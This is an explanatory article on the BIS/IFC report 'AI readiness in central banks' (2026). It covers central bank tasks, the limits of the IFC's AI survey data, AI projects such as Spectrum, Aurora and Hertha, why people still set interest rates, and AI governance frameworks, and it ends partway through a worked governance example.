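# AI readiness in central banks: the Bank for International Settlements report of October 2026

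## Central banks, the Bank for International Settlements and AI

A central bank is the public body in charge of a country's currency, or of one that several countries share. Its AI readiness is how far it has the strategy, rules, data, computing and staff to use artificial intelligence (AI) well. On 28 October 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Basel, Switzerland, owned by central banks, published Cova's report *AI readiness in central banks* (2026). It is number 19 in a series from the Irving Fisher Committee (IFC), a forum of central bank statisticians and economists that the BIS hosts. By then central banks had used some forms of AI in their statistics and economic research for years, and the BIS had been publishing advice on the newer forms for more than two years.

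### What central banks do

Central banks' best-known task is monetary policy. Many have stable prices as their main objective, and the law in some countries also requires them to support full employment, as the European Central Bank (ECB) explains in *What is a central bank?* (2015). Their main tool is the interest rate on loans to commercial banks. These loans are usually very short-term, and commercial banks pledge assets such as government bonds to get them. When the central bank changes this rate, commercial banks tend to change what they charge households and firms, which affects spending and prices.

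Central banks also look after the stability of the financial system. A commercial bank makes long-term loans with money that its depositors can withdraw at any time, so it can run out of cash even if it owns enough to cover its debts. The central bank can then lend it cash as the "lender of last resort". Many central banks supervise commercial banks to check that they do not take too many risks, while in other countries a separate authority does this.

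Payments between banks depend on the central bank, where commercial banks hold balances known as reserves. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the two banks settle the debt by moving reserves between them, as Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, explains in *What is a central bank?*.

Of central banks' tasks, statistics matters most to the origin of the 2026 report. Central banks have always collected figures for their own decisions. Dilip, Mdingi and colleagues date the first dedicated statistical departments to the period between the world wars in *The evolving role of central bank statistics*. In the decades after 1945, central banks also became recognised producers of official statistics for the public, mainly on their country's financial sector and its financial dealings with the rest of the world. Staff did much of this work by hand until the 1990s. Today the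 most common arrangement is a separate, centralised statistical unit, but a sizeable minority of central banks keep their statisticians inside an economics or research department.

A central bank holds payment records, confidential files on individual banks, long runs of economic data and a great deal of text. AI systems are good at working through such material, but much of it cannot simply be handed to an outside technology company.

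### The BIS and its statistics committee

The BIS was founded in 1930, has 63 central banks and monetary authorities as members, and employs about 600 people. According to the Bank of Botswana, its owners' countries account for about 95% of world output. One department provides banking services, helping central banks manage their reserves of gold and foreign currency. Another does economic research, and a third, the BIS Innovation Hub, develops and tests new technology with central banks. Exchanging information has long been part of the BIS's work. Dilip and colleagues quote a 1935 BIS text on gathering and exchanging economic data as a basis for "guiding credit policy".

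The BIS also hosts six committees of central bankers and supervisors. The best known, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, sets international standards for banks, such as how much capital they must hold. The IFC has a more modest role. It began in 1997 and is named after Irving Fisher, an American economist whose ideas influenced how countries compile national accounts. It had 92 members in January 2021, according to a BIS leaflet of that year, and 110 at the end of 2025, according to the BIS's *2025 IFC Annual Report* (2026). Its members are all the central banks that belong to the BIS, other central banks, and some international and regional organisations. Michele Bullock, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, became its chair in September 2025.

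IFC reports do not bind central banks, so a central bank that reads one on AI and changes nothing breaks no commitment. The committee's objective, in the BIS's *Terms of reference for the Irving Fisher Committee on Central Bank Statistics* (2025), is to "promote the exchange of views on statistical and data issues". Its listed activities include running surveys and workshops, producing reference material and identifying good practice, but not setting rules or inspecting or penalising members. The governors of the BIS's member central banks oversee the IFC by appointing its chair and approving its workplan. Yet even the annual report, which the governors cleared for publication in January 2026, carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the member institutions or of the BIS. The reports can still influence central banks because they show what other central banks are doing,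 and there are few other places to find this out.

The IFC, a committee on statistics, works on AI partly because machine learning, the branch of AI from which the rest has grown, finds patterns in data. Statisticians in central banks were using it to clean and check their figures well before chatbots became popular, and the IFC followed its members. Dilip and colleagues describe how the committee started with national accounts and monetary aggregates, turned to financial stability after the crisis of 2007–09, took up very detailed records and "big data" in the mid-2010s, and then moved on to machine learning and AI.

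As publishers of official statistics, central banks also have reason to care whether AI systems can read their figures correctly. People increasingly ask these systems about inflation or credit instead of consulting a statistical website, and the quality of the answers depends on how well the systems interpret the official figures.

In May 2025, the governors endorsed new terms of reference that extended the IFC's formal remit from statistics in the traditional sense to "issues related to data and their use in central banks". The terms list machine learning and AI among the subjects on which the committee should build a community of practice.

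### Machine learning, generative AI, language models and agents

In *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) the BIS defines AI broadly, as computer systems capable of tasks that normally require human intelligence. This definition covers both a program that spots typing errors in a table and one that carries out a research task alone, so narrower terms are more useful.

**Machine learning** covers methods that find patterns in data and use them to predict or classify, without anyone writing out the rules in advance. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the recorded outcomes in past data. Developers then judge the model by how well it performs on data not used in training.

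Statisticians at the ECB, for example, need to find faulty entries among the many transactions reported for the euro short-term rate, a benchmark for overnight borrowing by banks in the euro area. One suitable method is the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the records by their characteristics. Ordinary records resemble many others and take many splits to isolate, so a record isolated after a few splits is unusual and may be a mistake. The method works on numbers, but most of the data behind the rate are categories, so the ECB converts these into numbers before looking for outliers.

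**Generative AI** produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, usually in response to a written request, or prompt. The Bank of Italy has tried using it to summarise documents. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues report in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* that people with more education, and those who already knew the bank's *Economic Bulletin*, tended to prefer human-written summaries to the machine's.

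A **large language model** (LLM) is a generative model trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and summarise. The BIS explains how LLMs work in *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024). The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. It then adjusts each list based on the other words in the passage, a step called attention, so the list for "bond" may be close to the one for "treasury" in one text and "spy" in another. The model uses the adjusted lists to work out which word is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the process.

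This design makes LLMs versatile. A specialist had to gather data and train an older machine learning model for a single job, whereas anyone can give an LLM a new task in ordinary language. The design also explains their best-known fault, hallucination. An LLM can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact because a likely word is not always a true one. The Central Bank of Chile uses an LLM to follow, interpret and summarise legal documents on payments. Its developers trained the model further in Spanish for this purpose, a process known as fine-tuning.

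An **AI agent** carries out a task over several steps, using tools, with limited human direction. The ECB and the Bank of Thailand have both built chains of agents that fetch statistics for users. Araujo and colleagues give the example of a user asking for last year's inflation rate in Germany and Thailand. The first agent replaces "last year" with the actual year. A second splits the question into one per country, and a third turns each of these into a database query. Other agents can check the quality of the results and write the reply. An LLM without tools would answer from what it retained of its training text, and might well give the wrong year.

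The terms overlap because LLMs are one kind of generative AI, generative AI uses machine learning, and most current agents are built around a language model. A central bank that reports "using AI" could therefore mean an outlier check that its statisticians have run for a decade, or an agent with access to its databases. A poor outlier check wastes some of an analyst's time, while an agent that retrieves the wrong data series can put a wrong number into a briefing for the people who set interest rates.

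### How the BIS came to the subject

The IFC published on these techniques before generative AI became a priority for governors. It issued a bulletin on machine learning in central banking in November 2022 and another on data science in October 2023. Both grew out of its members' projects.

The BIS brought the subject to a wider audience on 25 June 2024, when it released the AI chapter of its Annual Economic Report five days ahead of the rest. The chapter, *Artificial intelligence and the economy*, addressed central banks both as observers who must judge how AI affects prices, jobs and financial stability, and as users of the technology. The BIS saw "an urgent need for central banks to raise their game" in both roles. The press release, *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), made the same point more bluntly and cited experiments already under way at the Innovation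 Hub. Project Aurora was looking for signs of money laundering in payments data, and Project Raven was applying AI to cyber security.

In the chapter, the BIS wrote that AI could not yet perform tasks that need logical reasoning and judgement. Its example was LLMs that solved a well-known puzzle but failed when someone changed the names and dates. Newer models have made this claim out of date, at least for reasoning. The chapter's advice to central banks did not depend on the claim and has, if anything, become more urgent.

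On 29 January 2025 the BIS published guidance on managing the risks, *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*. In it, a group of risk managers from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States proposed a framework for deciding on AI uses and controlling them. The proposals are the work of these seven institutions in the Americas, and the BIS's members as a whole had not negotiated them.

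In autumn 2024, before the governance report came out, the IFC surveyed its members to find out what central banks were doing with AI. It published the results on 28 April 2025 as IFC Report 18, *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, by Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues. Report 19 belongs to the same series.

In October 2025, the BIS submitted *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, dated 10 October, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. The paper was meant to show ministers how central banks and financial supervisors were using AI and what obstacles they faced.

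The last major publication before the 2026 report was IFC Bulletin 67, *Data science in central banking*, a volume on generative AI published on 31 March 2026. It collects the papers of a workshop that the IFC and the Bank of Italy held in Rome from 18 to 20 February 2025. AI changes a lot in thirteen months, so many of the projects in the volume are best read as a record of what central banks were building in early 2025. The overview chapter, by Araujo and colleagues, is more recent and draws on preliminary answers to the IFC's second survey on AI, which the committee ran in early 2026.

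## What the 2026 report assessed and found

### Cova's report and the idea of readiness

The BIS credits *AI readiness in central banks* to Juan Pablo Cova. Cova begins the abstract by observing that AI "has been gaining significant interest in central banks" because it could support many of their activities. Readiness is harder to establish than interest, since a governor can be keen on AI while the staff lack usable data or permission to put the data into an AI system.

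The IFC began its series of reports in 2015. According to the BIS's *IFC Publications* page, the BIS governors receive the reports for their annual review of the committee's work. Some present the results of a survey of central banks, and others the recommendations of a working group. The two reports before Cova's presented survey results, one on AI and the other on SDMX, the international standard for exchanging official statistics in machine-readable form. Report 16 instead set out a case for better measurement of the carbon content of goods and services, along with a proposed plan of work. The timing suggests that Cova may well have drawn on the IFC's second AI survey, from early 2026, but does not prove it.

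The BIS attached the same kind of disclaimer to Report 18 as to the IFC's annual report, and it makes sense to read Cova's report the same way.

The IFC surveyed central banks in autumn 2024, two years before Cova's report came out. The survey's figures are not Cova's findings, but they show what central banks have told the committee about their interest in AI and their spending on it, and how far such answers can support a judgement about readiness.

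Statisticians also use "AI readiness" in a narrower sense, to describe published data rather than the institution behind them. In its 2025 annual report on the IFC, the BIS mentions work at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe on the "AI-readiness of data products". A central bank could be ready in this sense but not as an institution if it published every series in a form that AI systems read correctly but forbade its own economists to use such systems.

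To measure the readiness of a whole institution, a researcher has to combine several scores, and the result depends on the method. Suppose a researcher scores two central banks from 0 to 5 on strategy, rules, data, computing and staff. The first gets 3 on everything. The second gets 5 for strategy, 4 for rules, 4 for computing, 2 for staff and 0 for data. Both average 3, yet the first could start a modest project tomorrow, while the second has no data to work with. Averaging lets a good strategy make up for missing data. If the researcher used the lowest score instead, the first bank would get 3 and the second 0, which is more accurate here but ignores everything the second bank has already built.

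### What the 2024 survey asked

Alberto Naudon, a board member of the Central Bank of Chile who then chaired the IFC, presented the 2024 survey at the committee's Rome workshop in February 2025. The survey covered 60 jurisdictions and had six chapters, the first three on scope and interest, expectations, and applications (Naudon, 2025, *IFC survey on central banks’ use of AI and ML*). Naudon dated the survey to September and October 2024, but the BIS wrote in its paper for the G20 that answers came in between September and November, so some central banks may have replied late.

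When asked how much they discussed AI and machine learning for their own internal use, 33% of central banks said extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. If all 60 answered, that is 20, 37 and 3 banks.

The question covered AI and machine learning together, so a discussion about outlier checks counted as much as one about language models. It was also about discussion, which takes little effort and usually comes before any decision to buy or build something. The 95% that were discussing the subject may therefore include central banks with several working systems and others that had held a few meetings.

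The budget question measured commitment more directly. Respondents gave the share of their total budget that went to AI and machine learning projects in 2021, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT, and in 2024, the year of the survey. They also forecast the share for 2027. According to the BIS's *2024 IFC Annual Report* (2025), resources for these projects had "remained limited so far", even though AI was becoming a key priority.

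The survey collected the budget shares in bands, such as less than 5%, 5–9.9% and 10–19.9%. A central bank that raised its AI spending from 0.5% to 4% of its budget would stay in the lowest band despite an eightfold increase. Another that went from 4.9% to 5.1% would move up a band after a change too small to matter. The bands can show whether AI has become a large item in central banks' budgets, but they would miss most of the growth from a low starting point.

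Shares of a budget are also a poor guide to what a central bank can afford. One per cent of a large central bank's budget may pay for a team of engineers and their computers, while 5% of a very small one's may not. It is also unclear which costs to count as AI spending. If an economist spends one day a week on a machine learning model, part of the salary is a cost of AI, but it normally sits in the research department's budget. Office software with a built-in AI assistant is similarly hard to classify.

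The other chapters suggest why central banks' interest in AI can far exceed their readiness for it. The BIS reported that few AI applications were running in the production of official statistics and that governance arrangements were at a very early stage. Its summary of Report 18 described central banks as "rapidly embracing" new data techniques but said many were still in the initial phase of adoption. Both descriptions can fit a single bank if its research department is enthusiastic about the techniques but other departments use almost none of them daily.

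Some of the answers could count either for or against readiness. Most central banks restricted their staff's use of AI tools, mainly because of concerns about confidentiality, privacy, cyber security and reputation. A well-prepared bank might do so after its risk department has studied the tools and decided which data may go into them, but an unprepared bank might give the same answer because its department has not had time to study the tools and has blocked them all. Asking who made the rule and when they last reviewed it would distinguish the two.

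In 2025, the survey's results appeared in the IFC's annual report, Naudon's presentation and Report 18. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) then summarised them in a policy brief for SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance. The BIS notes that its paper for the G20 that year also drew on Report 18. All five sources use the same set of survey answers, so finding similar statements in them does not make those statements more reliable.

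### Central banks that did not answer

The IFC had 107 members at the end of 2024, so a survey covering 60 jurisdictions leaves many of them out. Nobody knows how the missing members would have answered, but it is possible to work out limits on how much their answers could change the results.

Twenty of the 60 jurisdictions report extensive discussion of AI. If the 60 jurisdictions were 60 of the 107 members, the share of all members discussing AI extensively would be between 19% (20 of 107, if none of the 47 missing members did) and 63% (67 of 107, if all of them did). This is only a rough range, because the members include international and regional organisations as well as central banks, and a jurisdiction is not the same unit as a member.

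| Answer | Number out of 60 | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of 107 | Highest possible share of 107 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extensive discussion | 20 | 33% | 19% | 63% |
| Moderate discussion | 37 | 62% | 35% | 79% |
| No discussion | 3 | 5% | 3% | 47% |
| Any discussion | 57 | 95% | 53% | 97% |

Even in the worst case, most members were discussing AI, since 57 is more than half of 107. But the claim that a third were discussing it extensively might not hold, because the true share could be under a fifth or over three fifths.

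The gap between the lowest and highest possible share is about 44 percentage points in every row because it equals the proportion of members that did not answer (47 of 107). The committee would need replies from at least 97 members to bring the gap below 10 points.

The extremes are unlikely. If the missing members were half as likely as the respondents to discuss AI extensively, about 8 of them would do so, and the share among all members would be 26%. There is some reason to expect such a difference, because a central bank that has done nothing about AI has little to report and may not return the questionnaire. But a central bank with many AI projects may also not respond, if its staff are busy or the projects are confidential. The answers do not show which effect is larger.

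Members decided for themselves whether to reply, and a central bank's interest in AI could easily influence that decision. A conventional margin of error would not include any resulting bias, because it covers only the chance variation in a random sample. If the 60 members had been chosen at random, the usual formula would put the share discussing AI extensively between about 25% and 41%, with 95% confidence.

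### What self-reporting adds

Even a survey that every member answered would rely on central banks to judge for themselves whether they discuss AI "extensively" or "moderately". One bank may answer "extensively" because it has a monthly working group, while another whose board discusses AI at every meeting may answer "moderately" because most departments are not involved.

If 5 of the 20 central banks in the top group belonged in the middle one by a common standard, the share of respondents discussing AI extensively would fall from 33% to 25%. If instead 5 banks outside the top group had understated their activity and belonged in it, the share would rise to 42%. Together with the uncertainty about the missing members, this widens the possible range for the whole membership from 19–63% to 14–67%.

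The answers also depend on who fills in the form. That person may be a statistician who knows every machine learning project in the statistics department but hardly any in banking supervision or payments. Staff may be using AI tools that their managers have not approved, and a central bank is unlikely to report this in an official reply to an international committee. A central bank may also want to look modern or careful to its peers, and either wish could influence its answer when the options differ only by an adverb.

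The scope of a question can affect the findings as much as the honesty of the replies. SEACEN's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), from a research and training centre for Asian central banks, describes a growing focus on using AI across the institution. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), which draws on exchanges with 10 central banks, describes AI as only slowly entering the management of their reserves. The two accounts are compatible, because a central bank can use AI freely to search documents and still keep it well away from decisions about investing its gold and foreign currency.

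Questions with checkable answers are more reliable than questions about degree, because two central banks that give the same answer are more likely to mean the same thing. For example, a central bank can say whether it has a written AI policy, how many AI systems it uses regularly, and when it started using each one. These answers don't measure quality, since a written policy may be a poor one.

These problems grow when people compare one survey with the next, as they are bound to do with the IFC's 2024 and 2026 surveys. If all 60 original respondents gave the same answers in 2026, and 4 of 20 new respondents reported extensive discussion, the share reporting it would drop from 33% to 30% even though no central bank had lost interest.

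A rise could also mislead. If the second survey also drew 60 replies and 30 of them reported extensive discussion, the share of respondents doing so would rise from 33% to 50%. Among all 110 committee members at the end of 2025, the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. That range overlaps with the 19% to 63% for 2024, so the true share could have stayed the same or even fallen. Comparing only the central banks that answered both surveys, with the same question in the same words, would show how their answers had changed, but not what had happened at members that never replied.

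## What central banks use AI for

In its October 2025 paper for the G20, the BIS groups central banks' uses of AI into four areas: collecting data and compiling statistics, economic analysis for monetary policy, overseeing payments, and supervision and financial stability. Many of the systems sort or search more material than staff could read, and others pick out a few cases for a person to review.

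### Collecting and checking data

The ECB uses an isolation forest model to flag unusual records in the data behind the euro short-term rate. An unusual record may be correct, since a bank can have a good reason to borrow an odd amount. For checks like this, the BIS describes a two-step approach in which the model flags suspicious records and experts review them. The experts' verdicts also help improve the model.

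An example shows why the second step matters. Suppose a central bank receives 1,000,000 records, of which 1,000 contain errors. Its detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound records.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Records with errors | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sound records | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All records | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

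Only 900 of the 10,890 flags (about 8%) are real errors, so a central bank that deleted every flagged record would lose eleven sound records for each bad one. The detector is still very useful because an expert spending a minute per record could review the flagged ones in about four and a half working weeks, while checking all one million would take eight years.

Most of the flags are false because errors are rare. Even if the detector caught every error, only 9% of its flags would be real errors. Cutting the share of correct data that it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to 47%.

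### Economic analysis and forecasting

Central banks want to know how prices are changing before the official figures come out. The ECB collects about 4 million prices a day from the websites of shops in the euro area, which show current prices at least three weeks before the detailed monthly release. But economists cannot use them to estimate inflation until each product is assigned to a category from the official consumer price index. The BIS's *Project Spectrum* (2026) describes the solution that the BIS Innovation Hub, the ECB and Germany's Bundesbank developed together.

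The input is a product's name, description and category on a shop's website, along with the type of shop. The ECB's collection contains 34 million products in several languages. An embedding model turns each product's text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar products get similar lists. A much simpler program then compares the product with 30,000 others that people have classified.

In one version, the program finds the five most similar products and takes a majority vote on their categories. For a one-litre bottle of organic apple juice, three of the five were fruit juices, one was in the jam category and one in "other food", so the program correctly chose fruit juice. The other version uses a small neural network instead of the vote. Both versions output a category code, such as 01.1.1.3 for bread and bakery products.

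The team could also have given an LLM the full handbook of categories along with each product and asked it for the code. The team compared the methods on another 30,000 randomly chosen products that people had also classified.

| Method | Accuracy, weighted by consumer spending | Time and cost for 34 million products |
|---|---:|---|
| Embedding and five nearest products | 75% | About five days and EUR 1,500 |
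| Embedding and small neural network | 80% | About five days and EUR 1,500 |
| GPT-5 with the handbook | 86% | Over six months and EUR 500,000 |

The last six percentage points would have cost more than 300 times as much. The time and cost for GPT-5 are estimates based on a smaller test and prices at the time. A person classifying two products a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about 136 years.

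The accuracy figures probably make all three methods look worse than they are. When experts rechecked 250 of the human labels, they estimated that 8–10% were wrong. The test counted any disagreement with the human label as a mistake, so even a perfect classifier would have scored about 90–92%.

Some mistakes also matter less than others. Confusing men's clothes with women's does little harm to an inflation estimate because their prices tend to move together, but confusing butter with olive oil could do a lot of harm. Most of the errors stayed within the right broad division, such as food or clothing.

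A more serious limitation is that the products represent only about half of euro area consumer spending. The rest, such as rented housing and energy, either isn't sold in online shops or has prices that are hard to collect. The categories in which the five-product vote was at least 70% accurate make up 36% of spending.

*Project Spectrum* is intended for inflation analysts at the central banks. It has not yet shown how much their forecasts would improve, because the team worked with product descriptions and left out the prices. The BIS made comparing the results with official inflation figures a priority for the next phase. It also cites studies from Poland and Austria in which online prices improved short-term forecasts of food inflation, so some gain seems likely. The BIS's web page still listed the project as ongoing on 17 February 2026.

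Language models can also turn text into economic indicators. Denmark's central bank uses them to track the skills employers ask for in job advertisements, as Araujo and colleagues report in the IFC's March 2026 bulletin. But newer methods are not always better, and Bank Indonesia found that established techniques for grouping borrowers worked well for its analysis of Indonesia's external debt.

### Overseeing payments

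Commercial banks have to watch their customers' payments for signs of money laundering. Most rely largely on fixed rules, such as an alert for every large cash deposit. According to the BIS, it is not uncommon for 95% or more of the alerts these rules produce to be false. Launderers can avoid the rules by splitting a large sum into small payments. They can also pass the money through several banks, so that each bank sees only its own part of the chain.

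The BIS Innovation Hub tested a different approach in *Project Aurora*, completed in 2023. Real payment data are confidential and rarely show which customers are launderers, so the team simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The team then added two kinds of laundering to the data: chains of transfers through many accounts, and deposits kept just below the reporting threshold.

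The team then compared fixed rules with four machine learning models. It ran each on data from single institutions, from whole countries and from all six countries combined. The inputs included each payment's amount, date, method and parties, and the output was a list of suspected launderers. One of the models, a graph neural network, analyses who pays whom, so it can recognise a chain of payments that runs from one bank through a second to a third.

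Fixed rules at single institutions found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning found more than twice as many even when each institution worked alone, and a graph neural network using data from all six countries found about 80%. Much of the improvement therefore came from replacing the rules rather than from sharing data.

Sharing data raises a privacy problem. The team first tried to encrypt all the data in a way that still allows calculations, but the encrypted files were too large to handle. Instead, it encrypted the details that identify people and added random noise to the payment data. With this protection, a central system for all six countries found about 75% of the launderers and cut false alarms by 80% compared with fixed rules at single institutions. When the institutions kept their data and shared only updates to a common model, the model found slightly under 70% of the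 launderers and cut false alarms by 40%.

These are good results, but the simulation made the task easier than it would be with real data. Every record was complete and in the same format, laundering patterns stayed the same over time, and the team had deliberately included the kind of complex schemes that network analysis is good at finding.

The BIS plans a series of real-world trials for the second phase of *Project Aurora*, which could grow into a pilot, according to the project's web page, last updated in July 2025. That summer the Innovation Hub asked for case studies of privacy technology used against financial crime, to discuss at a workshop in Stockholm in October 2025. The second phase was still under way when the BIS submitted its G20 paper that month.

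*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, reported more modest gains from a larger simulation, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions in one country over a year. Banks working alone found 44% of the accounts involved in laundering. The operator of the payment system, which sees payments between all the banks but knows little about the customers, found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own information, they found 49%. The BIS puts the improvement at 12% overall and 26% for types of laundering that were not in the models' training data.

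The two projects' results probably differ mainly because their baselines differ. Aurora's threefold gain is relative to fixed rules at single institutions, while the banks in Hertha already used machine learning. Hertha also left out cross-border networks, where shared data may help most. A country whose banks still depend on fixed rules might get closer to Aurora's result, but its banks could get much of that gain without a shared system.

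Hertha also measured the false-alarm problem. When the payment operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were false. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flags were false. An isolation forest, which had no past cases to learn from, found 6% of the illicit accounts, and more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong because most unusual payment behaviour is harmless.

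In Hertha's design, the payment operator sends a risk score to the customer's bank but does not block accounts. The bank compares the score with what it knows about the customer and decides whether to investigate. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the bank reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that analyses such reports. The bank also tells the operator what it found so the operator can retrain the model.

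### Supervision and financial stability

The Central Bank of Brazil uses a system called ADAM to check whether commercial banks have set aside enough money for loans that borrowers may not repay, the BIS reports. A bank that underestimates its likely losses looks healthier than it is. ADAM analyses data on banks' borrowers and flags those on whom the lender has probably understated its losses. Supervisors can then require the bank to set aside more, but they need to look at the loan first, because a wrong flag could otherwise force the bank to tie up money for a loss that was never likely.

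Supervisors also have far more text than they can read. The US Federal Reserve's LEX system helps them find relevant passages in millions of files. Project Ellipse, from the BIS Innovation Hub, matches names in news reports with the firms on a supervisor's watchlist and sends an alert when a relevant story appears. Another Innovation Hub project, Raven, uses AI to read firms' documents on cyber security and answer questions such as whether a bank has a policy on reporting data breaches.

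Many newer tools use **retrieval-augmented generation** (RAG). They search a chosen set of documents for passages related to a question, then pass them to an LLM, which writes an answer based on them. The Federal Reserve Board uses this method to extract information from banks' annual reports and financial statements, according to Araujo and colleagues. RAG makes invented answers less likely, and it can show which passages an answer came from, so a supervisor can check the original before raising the matter with a bank.

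AI is harder to use for financial stability. Crises are rare and differ from one another, so a model has few past cases to learn from. The BIS suggests using AI to help build early warning indicators, with economists judging what the warnings mean. Economists cannot verify a warning as easily as a reporting error, because the crisis may be years away or never come.

### Applications in use and on trial

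In the 2024 IFC survey, only 25% of central banks had several AI applications in full production, which Araujo and colleagues classed as the most advanced group in Report 18. Another 63% were split almost evenly between those with a few applications in production and those with only pilot projects. The remaining 12% had no AI projects. If all 60 respondents answered, these shares correspond to 15, 38 and 7 central banks.

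The text of Report 18 describes the 25% as a share of AI applications, but the note to the chart defines it as a share of central banks. The difference matters because a central bank with three finished systems and forty trials would belong in the top group even though most of its projects were trials.

Of the applications reported in the survey, including pilots, 32% were for economic modelling and the analysis of sentiment in text, 30% for searching for or generating information, and 22% for work on data, such as finding outliers. Very few were for cyber security, although central banks expected AI to have a large effect there. Araujo and colleagues suggest that shortages of staff and computing resources may be holding back its use in this area.

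About 88% of central banks said they used generative AI, mainly to write text and code. This is consistent with the low figure for full production, because a bank counts as using AI even if only a few of its economists use a chatbot. Building a system that a department can rely on every day takes much more work, and requires agreement among several departments and approval from whoever is responsible for the risks.

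The BIS cites 2021 research in which most central banks were already using big data and AI in all four areas. That earlier survey seems to show wider adoption, but it asked what the banks used big data for, and a single research paper would have been enough for a yes.

The 2024 figures are two years old, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then. The preliminary results of the IFC's 2026 survey, in the March 2026 bulletin, cover rules, organisation and obstacles, but not the share of central banks with applications in production. In October 2025, the BIS listed nine Innovation Hub projects that used AI, of which only Ellipse was complete.

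### Why people still set interest rates

In the uses described in the BIS's G20 paper, AI supplies forecasts and indicators, but the governor or a committee always decides the interest rate.

One reason is that nobody can check a rate decision the way a statistician checks a flagged record, by asking the reporting bank for the right figure. The right interest rate can't be looked up, a decision's effects on inflation take time to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened at a different rate. A model would also have few past decisions to learn from. The ECB and the Federal Reserve each normally decide eight times a year, or 240 times in three decades, and the economy changed a lot over that time. Because rate decisions are so infrequent, automating them would also save little work.

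A central bank also has to explain its decisions, because policy works partly through what households, firms and investors expect it to do next. The BIS warns that complex models make it hard to explain why, for example, inflation is forecast to rise. If a governor could say only that a rate of 3.25% came from a model, the public would have little idea what might change the rate next time.

Monetary policy decisions involve values as well as forecasts. If inflation is high and unemployment is rising, someone has to decide how much extra unemployment is acceptable to bring inflation down sooner. The law gives that choice to officials whom a parliament can question and eventually replace. Public trust also matters. In a survey of US households that the BIS cites, people trusted generative AI less than human-run services, especially in areas such as banking and public policy.

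These arguments do not depend on people forecasting better than AI. Better models strengthen the case for using AI forecasts, but someone still has to decide how to weigh inflation against unemployment and be accountable for the decision.

AI can affect an interest rate decision even when only people vote on it. If a classifier puts butter in the same category as olive oil, or a summary omits the only survey with contrary results, the committee may set the rate based on a mistake that none of its members had a chance to see.

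## Who decides and who answers for AI use

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that determines who at a central bank approves AI tools, who checks their output, and which uses these people may allow. If a faulty AI summary misleads a committee, for example, the bank can identify who approved the tool and who should have checked the summary. The BIS governance report of January 2025, written by risk managers, found no entirely new way of managing AI risks and advised central banks to adapt their existing controls.

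### The risks

The risk managers sort the risks of AI into eight classes.

| Class of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic | The bank has no clear plan for AI and uses it in ways that harm its reputation |
| Operational | Staff do not understand a tool and depend on its supplier to run it |
| Information security, privacy and cyber security | A chatbot's provider stores confidential text from an employee's prompt, and the chatbot later reveals it to another user |
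| Information and communication technology | A tool for reading documents also has permission to delete them |
| Third party | A cyber attack disables a supplier that the bank relies on |
| Model | A summary contains an invented fact but sounds authoritative, so nobody checks it |
| Environmental, ethical and social | Biased training data lead to discriminatory results |
| Reputational | Any of these failures reaches the press |

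One event can fall into several risk classes. An employee who pastes a confidential file into a public chatbot creates a security problem, possibly a legal one (which counts as operational), and a reputational one if it becomes public. The classes are useful mainly because different people understand different risks. A committee of only IT staff might notice that an AI tool has permission to delete documents but overlook a copyright problem.

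The classes do not show how likely each failure is or how much harm it would do. Each central bank's senior management has to decide how much AI risk to accept, preferably before the bank adopts any tools. Generative AI is imprecise by nature, so a bank that accepts no risk of error cannot use it. The risk managers consider it safer for central banks that are new to AI to use it only in non-critical internal processes.

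### Three lines of defence

Many financial institutions divide risk control among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the unit that uses an AI tool. It proposes the tool, assesses the risks, tests the controls and watches for problems. The second line is risk managers and compliance staff, who write the policies for the whole bank and challenge the unit's assessment. The third line is internal auditors, who check independently whether the other two lines' controls work.

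The division makes sense because the people who know a tool best usually want it to succeed. Risk managers have less reason to favour it, but they depend on those people for much of their information. Auditors are the most independent, but they may not review the tool until a year after it is introduced.

The arrangement works less well if only a few people at the bank understand AI. The specialist who built a tool may then be the only person able to review it, even if the organisation chart shows three separate lines.

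### Ten actions

The risk managers recommend ten actions for putting AI governance into practice:

1. Set up an AI committee with members from different fields, or give the job to an existing committee.
2. Agree on principles for responsible use.
3. Write a framework for assessing AI projects and update existing rules to match.
4. Keep an inventory of the bank's AI tools.
5. Map the processes that could benefit from AI and the people each tool affects.
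6. Assess risks and controls before testing starts or a tool goes live.
7. Monitor the tools and report the results to the committee.
8. Report anomalies and incidents to the committee.
9. Train staff.
10. Review the framework regularly, because the technology changes quickly.

The committee comes first because someone needs the authority to refuse a project, and its members must be senior enough for departments to accept a refusal. Without the inventory, a bank cannot easily find out who is using a model that turns out to be faulty.

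These recommendations come from the risk managers' experience and industry standards, not from comparing central banks that took the ten actions with those that did not. It is therefore unclear which actions prevent the most harm.

### An example: summaries of confidential files

Suppose a central bank's supervisors receive 5,000 confidential files about commercial banks each year and want an LLM to summarise them. The head of the supervision unit proposes the tool and becomes its owner. The proposal lists the files the model would read, the people who would see the summaries, and the decisions that might depend on them.

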